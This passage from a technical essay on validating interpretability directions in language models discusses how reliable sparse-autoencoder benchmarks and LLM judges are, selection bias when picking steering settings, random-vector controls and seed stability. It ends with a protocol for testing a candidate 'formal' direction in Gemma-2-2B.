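To compare scores with the truth, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions and measured how closely each SAE's dictionary matched them. The rank correlation between this match and the TPP score was −0.03 when the test removed ten directions and 0.60 when it removed 500. But with 500 removed, the correlation was 0.71 for topics defined by rarer directions that the SAEs were too small to include, where a sound test should find no correlation.

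ICA scored highest on TPP when a small or moderate number of directions were removed, which is roughly where Chanin found TPP scores noisiest and least related to the ground truth. This is therefore weak evidence that ICA separates topics better, although Chanin tested only SAEs and TPP might behave differently for ICA.

Sparse probing did better, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on the concepts an SAE could have learned. However, with 16 coefficients nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on single concepts, even though the average similarity between learned and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can thus rank dictionaries correctly while large differences between them produce only small differences in score, which may explain why random parts lowered scores so little in the earlier experiment.

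### How far to trust the judge

The judge in the SNMF study had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human raters, but Shafran and colleagues checked it on only 50 completions, so the true value could plausibly be between about 0.66 and 0.89. The sample was balanced, so it probably contained more high scores than steered text usually gets, and a wider range of scores tends to raise a correlation. A judge that always scored half a point lower than people would still have a rank correlation of 1, so the check supports comparing methods but not reading much into the absolute scores.

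Jørgensen and Hansen found cases where the AxBench rubric led the judge to give a concept score of 0 to text that matched the direction's label. For example, with a direction labelled "spain" active, the model wrote a code example with a comment in Spanish. With the "training" direction, it drew a house out of the word "hypertrophy", the term for muscle growth. With an ornithology direction, it described Walt Disney as a mousy-looking bird raised among finches and sparrows.

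Some of these errors affect the overall score more than others. The Spanish code ignored the instruction and the house example was not fluent, so both would still have scored 0 overall. The Disney biography scored 1 on the other two scales, so a concept score of 2 would have raised its overall score from 0 to 1.2. The label can also cause errors, since "training" doesn't indicate that a judge should look for muscles. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher scores than the judge on some scales, but the researchers found no clear bias towards any steering method.

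### The best of fourteen settings

The SNMF study scored each direction at the best of its 14 settings, which inflates scores by chance. A useless direction whose completions score 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, whatever the setting, has a true average of 0.10. But the highest of its 14 averages, each over eight completions, would be 0.30 on average, two-thirds of the 0.45 that SNMF reached at its best layer.

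Applying the same selection to every method doesn't fully cancel the bias, because methods gain more from selection when their scores vary more between completions or when they have more settings to choose from.

Held-out selection, as in AxBench, removes the bias by choosing the setting on half of the prompts and scoring it on the other half. The useless direction's chosen setting still scores well by chance on the first half, but its expected score on the second half is 0.10. AxBench's scores are noisy, though, because each half has only five instructions.

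Jørgensen and Hansen used repeated cross-validation. They split their 20 instructions into four parts, chose the strength on three and scored it on the fourth, rotating until each part had been used for scoring. They repeated this ten times with new splits. Choosing the direction also requires separate prompts for scoring. If someone tests 100 factors and keeps the best, that factor's score on the prompts used to pick it is too high.

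### Effects that any push would have

A large enough vector changes the output whatever its direction. In the astronomical model, a misplaced detection map makes the model underestimate a galaxy's brightness. Kendiukhov added a difference-in-means vector to undo this error. At the strength fixed in advance, it recovered 46% of the lost brightness, while a random vector of the same length recovered 5%. At twice that strength, the figures were 89% and 66%, so the gap between the two vectors shrank from 41 points to 23.

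A control needs several random vectors, because a single one doesn't show how much their effects vary. With 19 random vectors, a useless direction would beat all 19 only about one time in 20.

How the random directions are drawn also matters. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a vector drawn uniformly from all directions mostly points where activations hardly vary, and it may have little effect on later layers. When Korznikov and colleagues drew their frozen directions to match the variation in real activations, explained variance rose from 43% to 57%. For steering, a simple control of this kind is the difference between two randomly chosen activations, rescaled to the right length.

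### Does the model use the direction?

A direction that beats random vectors can control the output, but the model may not use that direction when nobody is steering. Steering can push activations outside the range that the later layers received in training, and those layers' response may then be a poor guide to normal operation. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with SAE directions an exercise in "controlled damage".

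Kendiukhov's work on the detection maps shows that an unnatural intervention can mislead. Blanking the whole map to simulate a missed galaxy caused errors in estimated distance three to four times as large as those caused by maps from real misses. In 184 real misses, the survey's software never returned a blank map, because it still marked the galaxy's surroundings. That experiment changed the model's input, but the same reasoning applies to activations. If formality coefficients range from 0 to 5 on ordinary text and steering raises them to 25, a formal reply doesn't show what a coefficient of 5 does.

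A steering test can keep the coefficient within its normal range, for example by giving a casual text's activation the coefficient from a matched formal text. A removal test instead holds the coefficient at its average value. If the model relies on the direction to write formally, its replies should then become less formal even when the prompt asks for formality. Removal tests whether the direction is necessary for the concept, whereas steering shows only that it is sufficient. A real direction can still fail the removal test, because the model may represent the concept in several places and use another one.

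Even a direction the model uses may capture only part of the concept. In the astronomical model, the shift between correct and misplaced maps was similar from galaxy to galaxy, with an average consistency of 0.80. But it took 22 of the 768 dimensions to capture 90% of what the average shift missed.

### Training again with a new seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the outputs of one MLP layer in Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 directions and saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random starting weights differed. They paired the directions of the two SAEs one to one to maximise total cosine similarity, once using the reading vectors and once using the writing vectors. They counted a direction as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7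 each time.

Only 42% of the directions were shared between sparse autoencoders (SAEs). For SAEs with 131,000 directions on Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Even with nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the directions in each one had no counterpart in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries and more active directions per token reduced it. Overlap was also higher among ReLU SAEs than among Top-k SAEs.

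A direction that fails to reappear can still be meaningful. One that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had a label score of 0.87, although its similarity to its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cite a finding that unstable directions add little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do reappear. This is the rotation problem again, because two runs can find the same subspace but divide it into different directions. Before discarding an unstable direction, one can check whether a few directions from the second run combine to give it.

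Ghosh and colleagues also trained SAEs for Gemma-2-2B on less data and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was only slightly worse and probing accuracy was about the same, but just 2% of the directions strictly matched the reference. With 50 million, 29% did. That may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks, since even two runs on the full 500 million tokens don't agree completely.

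The recovery theorem by Nelson and colleagues gives conditions under which two runs must nearly agree. Reconstruction error and overlap must be low, the data must contain varied combinations of directions, and the coefficients must vary enough. Some changes to the SAE improve agreement. On artificial data, the average similarity between matched directions from two runs rose from 0.61 for a standard Top-k SAE to 0.94 with negative coefficients allowed, and to 0.999 with the five-step encoder and a penalty on overlap. On Pythia-160M, negative coefficients raised it from 0.81 to 0.87, but the five-step version lowered it to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training runs get stuck in different solutions.

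They also show that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable coefficients. Suppose a dictionary contains u, w and a direction along u + w. The activation 2u + w can then be written as 2u plus w or as u plus (u + w), and both use two directions. Two SAEs could therefore learn identical directions but activate different ones on the same text. For steering, this mainly affects labels, since the same direction could get a different name in each run.

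Agreement between directions can also be an artefact. Paulo and Belrose learned from the Google DeepMind team that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Korznikov and colleagues found that directions stayed close to their starting values early in training, so similar directions at neighbouring layers may partly reflect the shared start. PCA has no random start and returns the same mixture every time, so it can only be tested on new text.

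Checking whether a direction reappears is most useful when the check covers its vector and effect as well as its name. In the PCA study, 82.5% of style labels recurred across seeds, but the vectors behind them may not have been similar. In the astronomical model, steering results differed by up to 18 points between dictionaries that differed only in their seed.

### A protocol for one candidate direction

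Take a factor from Gemma-2-2B that someone has labelled "formal". The sample sizes below aim to detect moderate effects at a reasonable cost.

1. **Fix the claim.** Write down the label, the layer and the expected effect. Set aside 20 prompts for tuning and 100 for testing, none of them from the text that went into the factorisation.
2. **Test detection.** Collect 100 new formal texts and 100 casual texts on the same subjects, and measure how often a formal text has the higher coefficient. Guessing gives 50%, and with these numbers chance will rarely take the result outside 42–58%. Run the same test on 19 directions from a randomised version of the factorisation.
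3. **Tune.** Try seven strengths and both signs on the tuning prompts, which takes 280 replies. Drop any strength that raises the typical coefficient above its 99th percentile on ordinary formal text.
4. **Test the effect.** Generate one steered and one unsteered reply to each test prompt. Do the same with 19 random vectors of the same length, drawn as differences between activations, after choosing each one's better sign on the tuning prompts. Also test a difference-in-means vector with its own tuned strength.
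5. **Check the judge.** Have people rate 100 of the replies without knowing which method produced them. Include 50 that the judge gave 0 for the concept. If people overturn none of these, the true share of false zeros is probably below 6%.
6. **Measure the damage.** Compare accuracy on 500 multiple-choice questions with and without steering, which gives a standard error of about 2 points for each. Have the judge also rate the steered test replies for neighbouring concepts, such as legal language, and compare their length.
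7. **Remove the direction.** Ask for formal replies to the test prompts while holding the coefficient at its average value. Compare the drop in formality with the drop from doing the same to five other factors of similar variance.
8. **Run the factorisation again.** Use five new seeds and five new samples of text, and look for a factor with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original. Steer with the closest factor from each new sample on the test prompts.

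The steering and removal tests take about 4,600 replies, roughly 40 times as many as the SNMF study used per direction. More than half of these come from the random vectors and can be reused for every candidate at the same layer and length. The detection test takes little compute, so it makes sense to run it first and stop if the direction fails.

If 100 factors go through step 4, about five useless ones should beat all 19 random vectors by chance. With 99 random vectors, the expected number falls to one. A direction that passes every test except removal can still be used for steering, but it is weak evidence about how the model represents formality.
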